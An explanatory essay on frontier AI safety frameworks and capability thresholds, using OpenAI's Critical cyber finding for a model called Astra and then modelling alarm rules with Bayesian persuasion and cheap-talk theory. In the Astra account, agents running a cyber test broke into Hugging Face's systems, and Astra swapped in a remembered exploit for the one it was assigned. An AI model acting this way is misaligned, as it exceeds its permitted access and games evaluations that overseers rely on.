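# AI capability thresholds as advance commitments to sound an alarm

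## Capability thresholds and the duties they trigger

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, described in advance, at which a developer or regulator says stronger safeguards are required. Thresholds cover dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help. Developers of the most advanced models, called frontier models, publish their thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, which explain how a company plans to manage severe risks as its models improve. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

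Most thresholds are part of an if-then commitment, a promise of the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y". People who disagree about when X will happen can still agree on such a promise, because a company that thinks X is decades away gives up little by making it, and someone who expects X next year gets a commitment that covers the case they fear. The developer can also put off expensive safeguards until a model needs them. But the commitment only works if somebody notices that a model can do X and says so.

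The AI company Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on September 19, 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on December 18, and the version history on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page begins on May 17, 2024. Later that May, leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul. They agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable" (quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026).

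METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, lists twelve developers with a framework in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By METR's count, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* repeats, nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds. Nine state conditions for halting deployment, and eight state conditions for halting development. The designs vary a good deal. In the comparison by Bengio and colleagues, Cohere grades the likelihood and severity of harm in the setting where a model will run, while xAI sets its thresholds as scores on public benchmarks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that six more companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had promised a framework but not yet published one. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither published nor promised one, though laws in the European Union and California are starting to make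 frameworks compulsory.

### The four parts of a threshold

A threshold has four parts: a described level of capability, the tests relevant to it, the verdict on whether a model has crossed it, and the duty that a crossing triggers. People decide each part separately, sometimes more than a year apart. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is a useful example because OpenAI went through all four parts with a model named Astra in the summer of 2026.

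Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" (working attacks on flaws the software's makers do not yet know about) in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. OpenAI did not specify how many systems count as "many" or how much protection makes a system "hardened".

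No single test measures an ability of that kind, so OpenAI uses indirect measures. It runs automated tests and sets a score for each in advance that suggests the model may have reached the level. It can also run what it calls deep dives, such as trials led by human experts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, covers both. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated because Astra remembered published flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published one, and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new set from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. While working on that set, Astra found and exploited two zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's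 developers.

The expert-led trials came closer to the wording of the threshold. OpenAI's specialists supervised for safety but could not give Astra any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped a browser's protective sandbox, but the browser build turned out to lack some of the usual defenses. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also went from an ordinary user's rights to higher privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security lab, tested Astra on its suite of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

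At OpenAI, such results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, which can find that a model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more evidence. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI describes the verdict as a "holistic judgment", which the scores inform but do not determine. The Astra case suggests that this leaves a lot of room for interpretation. A strict reader of "hardened" could have concluded from Irregular's results alone that the model had not crossed the threshold, but OpenAI, which also had its own trials to go on, concluded that it had.

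On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. On September 1, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold. Both announcements are declarations, meaning public statements that a model has crossed a threshold or that the developer cannot rule this out. The August announcement was a precautionary declaration, because OpenAI made it without finding that a model had crossed the threshold.

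At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified them, and it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. When Astra reached that level, OpenAI paused the work on it that did not yet meet stricter security controls and extended its monitoring to all of Astra's tool use. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI also stopped some training for two weeks, but the threshold was at most part of the reason, because AI agents running one of its cyber tests had broken into Hugging Face's systems in a separate incident.

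On August 28, OpenAI restarted the large training run it had held back, and it released Astra on September 3, after judging its safeguards sufficient. On September 28, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. Someone who had read only the 2025 document could have predicted a halt, but not how much work it would cover or what would end it.

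### How the three best-known frameworks are built

OpenAI's framework covers three kinds of ability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets a High and a Critical level for each. A model at High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at Critical needs them during development as well. The framework is concerned with harms on the scale of thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it acknowledges this publicly, that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and that it stays more protective than the other developer.

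Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 8, 2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. AI reaches one if it can help people with basic technical training make known kinds of these weapons, and the other if it can replace the scarce experts needed to make novel kinds. Another concerns AI systems with enough access and autonomy that they could plausibly sabotage high-stakes work, such as the training of their successors. The last concerns AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research in sensitive fields, including AI.

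For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. The two can differ widely. For novel weapons, Anthropic expects that the industry standard would have to stop even well-resourced attackers from reliably getting around the safeguards or misusing stolen models. Its own plan is to cover a wider set of uses with protections at least as strong as those it already has for known weapons, and to share policy recommendations with governments. Anthropic makes a stricter promise for the case where it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

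Anthropic mostly declines to specify in advance which tests will determine whether it has crossed a threshold, because it does not think the field can do so yet. Instead, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether it believes it has crossed a threshold and why. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination. For models that only its own staff use, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has analyzed publicly. This design probably shows observers more of the developer's reasoning than OpenAI's does but gives them fewer fixed criteria to check it against.

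Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 17, 2026) centers on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without added mitigations. Google DeepMind pairs these with alert thresholds, which are scores on early-warning tests, set low enough to leave time to prepare before a model reaches the critical level. A model can therefore pass an alert threshold without Google DeepMind concluding that it has reached the critical level, so an outsider who hears of an alert can't conclude that either. Version 3.1 also added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes that addition but criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

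### False alarms, missed alarms and what silence is worth

An observer is anyone outside the developer, such as a government, a customer or a member of the public, who has to decide how to act on what the developer announces. Observers seldom see the full tests. They get either a declaration or silence, and silence here includes an explicit statement that a model has not crossed a threshold. OpenAI's system card for Astra contains both. Besides the verdict on cybersecurity, OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution and stated that it did not reach High in AI self-improvement.

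A developer raises a false alarm if it declares that a model has crossed a threshold when it has not, and misses an alarm if it fails to declare a real crossing. With a given set of tests, a developer can usually make one error rarer only by making the other more common. In one of the biology tests, Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about hands-on laboratory know-how, well under the expert mark of 80%. But it had refused to answer many of the questions, and a model can refuse a question it knows how to answer. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a success, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI used the higher score for its verdict, accepting a greater chance of a false alarm to reduce the chance of missing a real crossing.

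An observer starts with a prior probability that a model has crossed a threshold, then updates it after the developer declares a crossing or stays silent. As an invented example, suppose that 20 models out of 100 have crossed a threshold. The developer declares 16 of those 20 crossings and raises false alarms about 4 of the other 80 models.

| | Declaration | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | 16 | 4 | 20 |
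| Not crossed | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The observer starts with a 20% probability that the threshold has been crossed. Of the 20 declarations, 16 are correct, so a declaration raises that probability to 80%. The threshold has also been crossed in 4 of the 80 cases without a declaration, so silence lowers the probability to 5%. If the developer never declared anything, silence would leave it at 20%. How much silence should reassure the observer therefore depends on how likely the developer is to declare a crossing when one occurs.

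The declaration rate is the probability that the developer declares a crossing if one has happened (16 in 20, or 80%, in the example). It can be much lower than the accuracy of the tests suggests. OpenAI aims for tests with "high precision and high recall", meaning that most of their alarms are correct and they miss few crossings. But observers may not learn of a crossing that a test detects, because the people who gave the verdict read the evidence differently or because nobody published the result.

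It also matters whether a developer promises to inform observers or to act. A developer could strengthen its safeguards without telling anyone, or announce a crossing and change nothing, though a government might still find the announcement useful. Observers can learn from a developer's silence only if the developer has an alarm rule, which sets in advance which findings lead to a public alarm and which to silence. OpenAI's framework is more definite about safeguards than about alarms. Its promise to publish test results covers major deployments, and Astra was still unreleased on August 7. OpenAI went public within a day of reaching its conclusion, but that promise did not require it to, so observers have little basis for assuming that the next alarm would come as quickly, or at all.

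In each of these frameworks, the developer describes the capability level, chooses most of the tests, decides whether a model has reached it, and carries out the duty that follows. The developer can also revise the framework. Bengio and colleagues found that outside assessments of whether developers keep to their frameworks remain limited, partly because little information is public and no standardized external audits exist. This raises the question of what an observer who cannot see the tests can learn from an announced threshold.

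## Reading a threshold as an alarm rule chosen in advance

A developer that announces a threshold decides in advance what it will reveal and what it will keep quiet about. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) presents an economic theory of such choices. Before learning the truth, a sender commits to a rule linking the truth to messages. A receiver who knows the rule sees the message, works out how likely each possible truth now is, and acts. The sender cares what the receiver does, and the receiver knows this.

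Their main example is a prosecutor who wants convictions regardless of guilt. The judge initially believes that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must report the full result. An investigation that always uncovered the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does better with a less accurate investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of the innocent ones. It points to guilt in 60% of cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict, even though the judge knows why the prosecutor designed the investigation that way.

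A developer with a binding alarm rule is in a position similar to the prosecutor's. It chooses the threshold and most of the tests before it knows how capable its next model will be, and observers then get either a declaration or silence. If the developer wants observers to leave it alone, silence favors it, just as evidence of guilt favors the prosecutor.

### A model that is either dangerous or safe

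Suppose a developer and its observers agree that the developer's next model has a 40% chance of being dangerous. The observers intervene, for example by blocking the release, when they think the probability of danger is above 20%. This limit makes sense if they consider leaving a dangerous model alone four times as bad as intervening against a safe one. The developer wants no intervention, whether or not the model is dangerous. If it announces nothing, the observers' estimate stays at 40% and they always intervene.

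The developer's best rule is to declare 62.5% of dangerous models and no safe ones. If 40 of 100 models are dangerous, it declares 25 of them and stays silent about the other 15 and all 60 safe ones. Since 15 of those 75 undeclared models are dangerous, observers who hear no declaration put the chance of danger at exactly 20%, and they do not intervene.

The developer cannot do better, because observers' beliefs have to average out to the 40% they started with. Silence prevents intervention only if observers then put the probability of danger at 20% or less, and after a declaration they can put it at no more than 100%. If the developer stayed silent more than 75% of the time, the average would fall below 40%. In general, if the initial probability is p and observers tolerate a probability of up to t, the developer can stay silent in at most (1 − p)/(1 − t) of cases, provided that p is above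 t. When p is 60% and t is still 20%, the developer can stay silent in half of all cases and has to declare five in six dangerous models. When p is below t, observers would not intervene anyway, so the developer has no reason to promise an alarm.

In practice, a developer would not pick 62.5% of its dangerous models at random. It could get a similar rate from a definition that covers only the clearest cases, or from tests that miss some of the others.

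The table compares this rule with two alternatives. It counts a loss of 1 for each needless intervention and 4 for each dangerous model that observers leave alone.

| Rule (per 100 models) | Models left alone | Dangerous models left alone | Needless interventions | Observers' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No announcements | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Developer's best rule | 75 | 15 | 0 | 60 |
| Every dangerous model declared | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

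The rule that is best for the developer leaves observers no better off than if they had no information. When the developer stays silent, they are indifferent between intervening and holding back, so they would do equally well by ignoring the announcements and intervening every time. A developer that declared every dangerous model would remove the whole loss and still avoid intervention in 60 cases out of 100. It declares fewer to avoid intervention in another 15.

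At exactly 20%, observers are indifferent between intervening and not, and the calculation assumes that they don't intervene. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) finds that in most cases it makes no real difference if the receiver might break such ties against the sender, because the sender can reveal slightly more and remove the tie. Here the developer could declare about 65% of dangerous models. Observers would then put the probability of danger at 19% when the developer is silent, so they wouldn't intervene. The developer would face intervention in only about one more case per hundred overall.

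### What silence is worth without a commitment

All of this depends on the developer keeping to its rule. Once tests show that a model is dangerous, the developer would rather stay silent, even though the rule usually calls for a declaration. If nothing holds it to the rule, it will stay silent about every model. Observers who expect this learn nothing from its silence, so they keep their estimate at 40% and always intervene, even when the model is safe.

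Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk, because the sender gives up nothing by sending a message and has made no binding promise about when to send one. The classic analysis, *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982), shows that a sender whose interests partly match the receiver's will report only a range in which the truth lies, and that the reports are more informative when their interests are closer. *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of MIT lecture slides, covers the extreme case of a sender who wants the receiver to take the same action whatever the truth is, and who therefore cannot convey any information.

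In the example, committing to a threshold in advance raises the number of models that observers leave alone from 0 to 75 out of 100, so even a developer that cares only about avoiding intervention has a reason to publish thresholds and make them believable. OpenAI lists "build trust" among the aims of its framework, an aim equally consistent with self-interest and public spirit.

Kamenica and Gentzkow describe several settings in which real senders can commit. American prosecutors must by law disclose material evidence that favors the accused. Medical researchers must register a trial before enrolling anyone if they want a major journal to consider the results. Capability thresholds usually bind developers less tightly. OpenAI sets some test scores in advance, somewhat like registering a trial, but its final verdict is a holistic judgment that observers cannot redo. If observers think the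 developer might depart from its rule, they find its silence less reassuring. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies this problem. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication benefits the sender more than full commitment does, so 75% is the most the developer in the example can achieve.

Verifiable evidence may partly replace a promise. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) studies a sender who runs tests in private and shows only the results it likes, but cannot fake them. The receiver does not know how many tests the sender ran, so it discounts a good result. Under fairly general conditions, the sender can still do as well as with full commitment by designing tests whose good results are convincing even after the discount. But the sender has to show something, because the receiver can treat silence as a bad sign. A developer without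 a credible alarm rule would therefore have to publish results, since its silence would not reassure anyone.

Hidden follow-up tests may be less of a problem than they seem. In Dai, Fudenberg and Pei's *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), the sender commits to one public test but can run more in private and disclose only the helpful results. This can hurt the sender's credibility if the receiver is unsure how many private tests the sender can run and if another good result could get the sender a better response. In the two-state example, another good result could not help the developer, because after silence it already has what it wants, and after a declaration observers are certain that the model is dangerous. The problem would return if observers had a middle option, such as allowing a limited release, because the developer could then look for favorable evidence to get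 a full one.

### How high a self-interested developer sets the threshold

Real thresholds divide a range of abilities. Suppose a model's capability is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and observers intervene when they expect it to be above 0.4 on average. Without announcements, they expect 0.5 and always intervene. An observer who could see the true capability would intervene only when it was above 0.4.

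The developer announces a threshold and sounds the alarm for every model above it. If it sets the threshold at 0.4, the level at which an informed observer would act, observers infer from silence that capability is between 0 and 0.4. They then expect 0.2, well below their limit. The developer can therefore raise the threshold to 0.8, where the average capability below it reaches 0.4. It now stays silent 80% of the time, and an informed observer would have stopped half of the models it stays silent about.

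Online platforms can use the same kind of rule, as Feng, Ho and colleagues explain in *Less Rational, More Transparent* (2026). A platform that wants people to buy can give the same badge to every product above some quality, with the cutoff low enough that a buyer who sees the badge is only just willing to buy. Buyers then accept some products that they would reject if they knew the exact quality. A developer's silence works like the badge because it groups stronger models with weak ones, so observers accept some models that they would reject if they knew the exact capability. The threshold is exactly twice the observers' limit only because every capability is equally likely. If weak models were more common than strong ones, the developer could set it even higher.

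Observers again gain nothing from the threshold. Suppose the benefit of intervening is the model's capability minus 0.4, so intervening against a weak model does harm. Intervening against every model yields an average benefit of 0.1. With the threshold at 0.8, observers intervene against a fifth of models, with an average benefit of 0.5 per intervention, which also comes to 0.1 across all models. With full information, observers would average 0.18.

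A self-interested developer who sets a threshold this way puts it at the highest point where silence still reassures people, not at the point where models become dangerous. An observer who assumes that every model below the threshold is safe will be wrong about many of them, even if the developer follows its rule perfectly. Extra information is also especially useful when the developer has stayed silent. If an outside test showed that an undeclared model was above 0.4, observers would expect its capability to be 0.6 and intervene.

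It is hard to tell whether real developers do this. OpenAI's framework covers only very large-scale harms, and many observers would probably want to act before a model could cause them. But a developer honestly trying to avoid costly safeguards for harmless models might also set a high threshold. To distinguish the two motives, we would need to know at what level well-informed observers would act.

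### Where real thresholds depart from the theory

Both examples assume that the developer only wants to avoid intervention, which does not fit OpenAI's behavior well. Such a developer would never raise a false alarm, because that would bring on a needless intervention. Yet OpenAI risked false alarms when it counted Astra's refusals on a biology test as successes, and again when it announced that it could not rule out a Critical model. It said it made that announcement to be transparent with the public and the safety and security communities.

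OpenAI has also warned people before its models reached a threshold. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. GPT-5 had scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI had given a similar warning about biological weapons that June, and it rated ChatGPT Agent as High on release in July. These warnings are evidence that OpenAI doesn't simply want to stay silent. They are weaker evidence of what it would do with a finding that might lead a government to block a release, because a High rating mainly requires safeguards that OpenAI runs itself.

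A developer that cares about harm can still choose the same alarm rule as one that does not. In the two-state example, suppose the developer gains 1 from avoiding intervention and loses h if observers leave a dangerous model alone. If h is below 1, it still wants to avoid intervention against dangerous models, so it chooses the same rule and declares 62.5% of them. If h is above 1, it wants observers to stop dangerous models, so it declares them all, and observers can believe its silence even without a commitment.

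The change is less abrupt when observers can adjust the strength of their response. Suppose they match the response to the capability they expect, on the same scale from 0 to 1, and the developer always wants a response 0.1 weaker than that. In the version of Sobel and Crawford's theory that Wolitzky works through, a developer with no commitment could then send only two credible messages, separated by a threshold at 0.7. Silence would bring a response of 0.35 and an alarm a response of 0.85. At 0.7 the developer wants a response of 0.6, which is halfway between the two, so it has no reason to lie on either side of the threshold. If it wanted a response at least 0.25 weaker, it could not credibly say anything.

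With a commitment, the same developer would choose to reveal the exact capability, however large the constant gap. Vague messages cannot lower the average response, since observers' beliefs must still average to what they believed beforehand, but they make each response less accurate. Kamenica and Gentzkow find something similar for a lobbyist who funds a study to influence a politician. The lobbyist does best with a study that reveals everything if their preferred policy shifts with the facts more than half as fast as the socially best policy, and with no study if it shifts less than half as fast. Commitment therefore remains useful when motives are mixed, but the threshold need not be too high, and observers may gain a lot.

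Other motives could lead to too few warnings or too many. The ten studies in *Crying wolf* (2024), with 5,342 participants, found that people hesitate to warn about unlikely, large-scale risks because they expect blame if nothing happens. AI researchers showed the same reluctance. It was stronger when the person was the only one giving a warning, as a developer with an unreleased model often is. *Warning Against Recurring Risks*, a theoretical study prompted by the World Health Organization's pandemic alerts, models a public agency that wants people to act. The agency still downplays threats when its reputation is poor and sometimes exaggerates them when its reputation is good.

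Real developers also have several audiences, which can help observers. Suppose the two-state example also includes a bank that stops using the developer's models if the probability of danger is above 5%. To keep the bank as a customer, the developer has to declare about 92% of dangerous models, and it stays silent 63% of the time instead of 75%. The developer will accept this if keeping the bank is worth at least about a fifth as much to it as avoiding government intervention. The government's loss then falls from 60 to about 13, although its own limit has not changed.

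That benefit depends on everyone hearing the same message. Developers can share information privately with governments, but their promises to do so can be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one framework a score of 50% for information sharing, partly because its developer only "aims" to tell the authorities when a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated risk to public safety. Observers may also react to one another. *Panics and Early Warnings* (Basak and Zhou, 2025) shows that a prompt disaster alert can prevent panic, because people can wait for the alert instead of acting early out of fear of what others will do.

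A developer that does not know exactly how much observers will tolerate should also set a lower threshold. In the capability example, suppose the developer knows only that their limit is between 0.3 and 0.5. With a threshold of 0.8, silence leaves observers expecting 0.4, and there is still a 50% chance that they intervene, so the developer avoids intervention only 40% of the time overall. With a threshold of 0.6, silence leaves them expecting 0.3, which is within every possible limit, so the developer avoids intervention 60% of the time. Observers whose limit is 0.4 then get a benefit of 0.16, close to the 0.18 they would get from full information. Feng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about users who respond somewhat unpredictably. A single cutoff is still the best rule for the platform, but the platform should reveal at least as much as it would to perfectly rational users.

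The theory still applies when the developer does not know whether its model is dangerous, as long as the rule covers the best evidence it can get. In the two-state example, tests that missed a fifth of dangerous models and raised no false alarms would not change the outcome, because the developer would still declare 25 dangerous models out of the 32 it found. But if the tests missed half, there would be 20 undetected dangerous models for every 60 safe ones. Even if the developer declared every dangerous model it found, observers who heard no alarm would put the chance of danger at 25%, so they would intervene with or without an alarm. A developer that wants its silence to reassure people therefore has a reason to improve its tests until they catch 62.5% of dangerous models, but no reason to improve them further.

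Unclear evidence is harder to deal with. Anthropic hoped that thresholds defined in advance would give the whole industry clear points at which to act, but according to AI News it ran into what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and took another 25 days to find that it was. If an alarm rule does not cover such periods, observers cannot tell whether silence means the tests found nothing or the developer is still deciding.

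A real declaration also creates a duty, whereas in the theory a message affects the sender only through the receiver's response. The training run that OpenAI held back in August was its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI said that the possible Critical finding had made its work on safeguards more urgent. The prospect of such burdens gives a developer another reason to stay silent, so observers need stronger grounds for trusting its silence. A declaration is easier to trust, because a developer has little reason to take on a burdensome duty when its tests have found nothing.

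## Credibility when the developer can bend the rule

The more likely observers think a developer is to follow its announced rule, the more they should trust its silence. Most examples so far have set this probability, the developer's credibility, at 100% (a binding commitment) or 0% (cheap talk), but real developers presumably fall somewhere in between. A developer might override an unwelcome verdict, run extra tests in private and publish only the helpful results, or sound the expected number of alarms about the wrong models. Economists have studied all three kinds of deviation, and some do much less damage than others.

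### Overriding the verdict

In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a sender announces how an institution will report, but the institution follows the announced procedure only with some probability. Otherwise, the sender learns the truth and chooses the message. The receiver sees the message without knowing whether it came from the announced procedure or from the sender. OpenAI's arrangements are somewhat similar, because its leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the determination themselves, so credibility depends on whether those two people would apply the policy even when doing so hurts the company.

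In the earlier example, the developer's next model has a 40% chance of being dangerous, and observers intervene when they put the danger above 20%. With full credibility, the developer's best rule was to declare 62.5% of dangerous models. Now suppose its credibility is 80%, and that in the other 20% of cases it stays silent whatever it has found. If it announces the same rule, it will declare only 50% of dangerous models (80% of 62.5%). Out of 100 models, it stays silent about 20 dangerous ones and 60 safe ones, so observers put the danger at 25% after silence and intervene.

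The developer can fix this by announcing a stricter rule. If it promises to declare 78% of dangerous models, it will declare 62.5% of them after overrides, and its silence will reassure people again. In general, the promised rate multiplied by credibility has to be at least 62.5%. Since the promised rate can't exceed 100%, no alarm rule can make silence reassuring if credibility is below 62.5%.

| Credibility | Lowest declaration rate the developer can promise | Chance of danger after silence if it promises to declare every dangerous model |
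|---|---|---|
| 100% | 62.5% | 0% |
| 90% | 69% | 6% |
| 80% | 78% | 12% |
| 70% | 89% | 17% |
| 62.5% | 100% | 20% |
| 50% | No rate is enough | 25% |

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) derives the general condition. If p is the initial probability of danger and t is the highest probability that observers tolerate, credibility must be at least (p − t)/(p(1 − t)). With t at 20%, the minimum rises from 62.5% to 83% when p rises from 40% to 60%. For the bank that tolerates only a 5% chance of danger, the minimum is 92% even when p is 40%. A developer therefore needs more credibility as its models become more likely to be dangerous, and trust that was enough for one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

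When the developer's credibility falls from 63% to 62%, observers go from leaving it alone in 75 cases out of 100 to never doing so. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* calls such a drop a collapse of trust, and proves that one occurs at some starting belief and some level of credibility whenever the sender benefits from commitment. Lipnowski and colleagues also show that these drops are rare near full credibility, where slight doubts usually leave the sender almost as well off. A developer therefore doesn't need full credibility, but it may not know how close it is to the cutoff, because credibility depends on what observers believe.

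Credibility depends on the chance that the developer follows the rule once the tests have found something dangerous. A developer that wants to avoid intervention has no reason to override a verdict that its model is safe, so a long record of following the rule with harmless models is weak evidence of credibility. Imperfect tests also make the requirement harder to meet. If the tests catch 80% of dangerous models and credibility is 80%, even the strictest rule produces a declaration rate of 64%, which is only just enough. If the tests catch 75%, the rate falls to 60%, and observers intervene when the developer declares nothing.

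Extra credibility does not automatically help observers. In the two-state example, their loss is 60 at every level of credibility, because a more trusted developer can commit to a looser threshold. If the developer had to keep the strictest rule, raising its credibility from 62.5% to 90% would cut the observers' loss from 60 to 16. Outside checks on a developer's verdicts therefore help observers most when the developer can't respond by loosening its threshold.

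Observers with a middle option can even gain from some distrust. In the main example in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a head of state wants a firm to invest as much as possible. The firm can make a large investment (2), a small one (1) or none. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad, and the firm makes the large investment only if it thinks the chance of a good economy is at least 75%. If the central bank is fully independent, the head of state commissions a vague report that moves the firm's estimate of that chance to either 75% or 25%. The firm then invests 1.5 on average, and its expected profit is 0.25, the same as without any report.

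If the bank resists the leader's pressure only two-thirds of the time, the firm no longer makes the large investment in response to the vague report, so the leader does best to commission a report that reveals the truth whenever the bank is independent. Average investment falls to 1.33, but the firm's expected profit rises to 0.33. Observers who could allow a limited release are in a similar position to the firm, so a developer they half trust might have to promise more precise warnings than one they trust fully. If the bank resists less than two-thirds of the time, however, no report can bring about a large investment, the leader gains nothing from an informative one, and the firm's profit returns to 0.25.

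### Testing again in private

Suppose instead that nobody can override a public test's result, but the developer can retest the model in private. In an example from Dai and colleagues, the receiver chooses among three actions, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the sender. It takes the one worth 3 if it thinks the chance of a good state is above two-thirds, the one worth 0 if it thinks the chance is below one-third, and the one worth 2 otherwise. If the sender is a developer and the good state is a safe model, the three actions could be a blocked release, a limited release and a full release.

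Suppose 25 models in 100 are safe. With full commitment, the developer's best public test passes all 25 safe models and 50 of the 75 dangerous ones. A third of the models that pass are safe, which is just enough for a limited release. Now suppose the developer can run a conclusive private test on each model that passes. If the model is safe, the developer publishes the proof and gets a full release. If the model is dangerous, the developer keeps quiet and hopes to keep the limited release.

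Observers who know that this might be happening will treat a pass without further proof as a bad sign. If they think there is a 50% chance that the developer could run the private test, they expect such passes to come from 12.5 safe models and 50 dangerous ones. A model with such a pass then has a 20% chance of being safe, so they block it. The developer could fall back on a public test that reveals everything, but it would get half the payoff it would get if it could promise not to test again.

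The problem would disappear if observers knew how many extra tests the developer could run. If they knew the number was five, the developer could run five uninformative tests and publish all the results, which would prove that it was hiding nothing. Dai and colleagues show that the sender then gets its full-commitment payoff, and that it can still come close if receivers are nearly certain of the number. It falls well short when receivers find many numbers plausible. That is probably normal with AI developers, because outsiders have little idea how many evaluations a company could run before a release.

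Medicine's rules on registering and reporting trials have had mixed success. Dai and colleagues cite a study of 4,209 trials whose results legally had to be reported within a year, and about 41% met the deadline. A ban on follow-up tests would not be a good alternative. OpenAI had a sound reason to test Astra again after its suspicious score on ExploitBench, and it reported both results. But unless a developer publishes every test it ran, outsiders can't easily distinguish a follow-up like that from a search for a more convenient score.

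### Sounding alarms about the wrong models

Observers who cannot check individual verdicts may still be able to count them. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) studies a sender who can depart from its announced rule as long as it sends each message as often as promised. For example, a university that has promised a certain share of A grades can't give everyone an A without people noticing, but it could give the A's to the wrong students.

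The sender would want to do this only if it gains from the swap. Lin and Liu describe a used-car seller who faces the same odds as the prosecutor. Only 30% of the cars are good, buyers want at least a 50% chance of a good one, and the seller's ideal test would pass 60% of cars. But the seller values an unsold good car more than an unsold bad one, so it would rather fail all the good cars and pass bad ones in their place, keeping the pass rate at 60%. Buyers anticipate this and buy nothing. A school with the same proportions of strong and weak students has no reason to make such a swap if it prefers to place its strong students, so employers can believe its grades.

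In the two-state example, observers would expect 25 alarms per 100 models. The developer could sound all 25 about safe models and stay silent about the dangerous ones, but if it only wants to avoid intervention, it gains nothing, because 75 models avoid intervention either way. Lin and Liu prove that every rule is credible for a sender that is indifferent to danger in this way, provided that receivers can observe how often it sends each message.

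But dangerous models are often the most capable ones, and the most valuable to sell. Suppose the developer gets a payoff of 1 if observers leave a safe model alone, and 1 + v − h if they leave a dangerous one alone, where v is the extra commercial value of the dangerous model and h is how much the developer minds the harm. If v is larger than h, the developer gains from every swap. It is then in the same position as the car seller, and observers should ignore its alarms. If h is at least as large as v, the developer has no reason to swap. This requirement is weaker than for a developer with no commitment, which would declare dangerous models only if h outweighed the whole benefit of avoiding intervention.

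All of this assumes there are enough verdicts to count. A university gives out thousands of grades a year, while a frontier developer may assess only a handful of major models. A developer that follows the 25-in-100 rule still has a 24% chance of staying silent about five models in a row and a 6% chance for ten. Observers would have to see eleven silent verdicts in a row before that probability fell below 5%. If they expected an alarm for only one model in 20, they would have to see 59.

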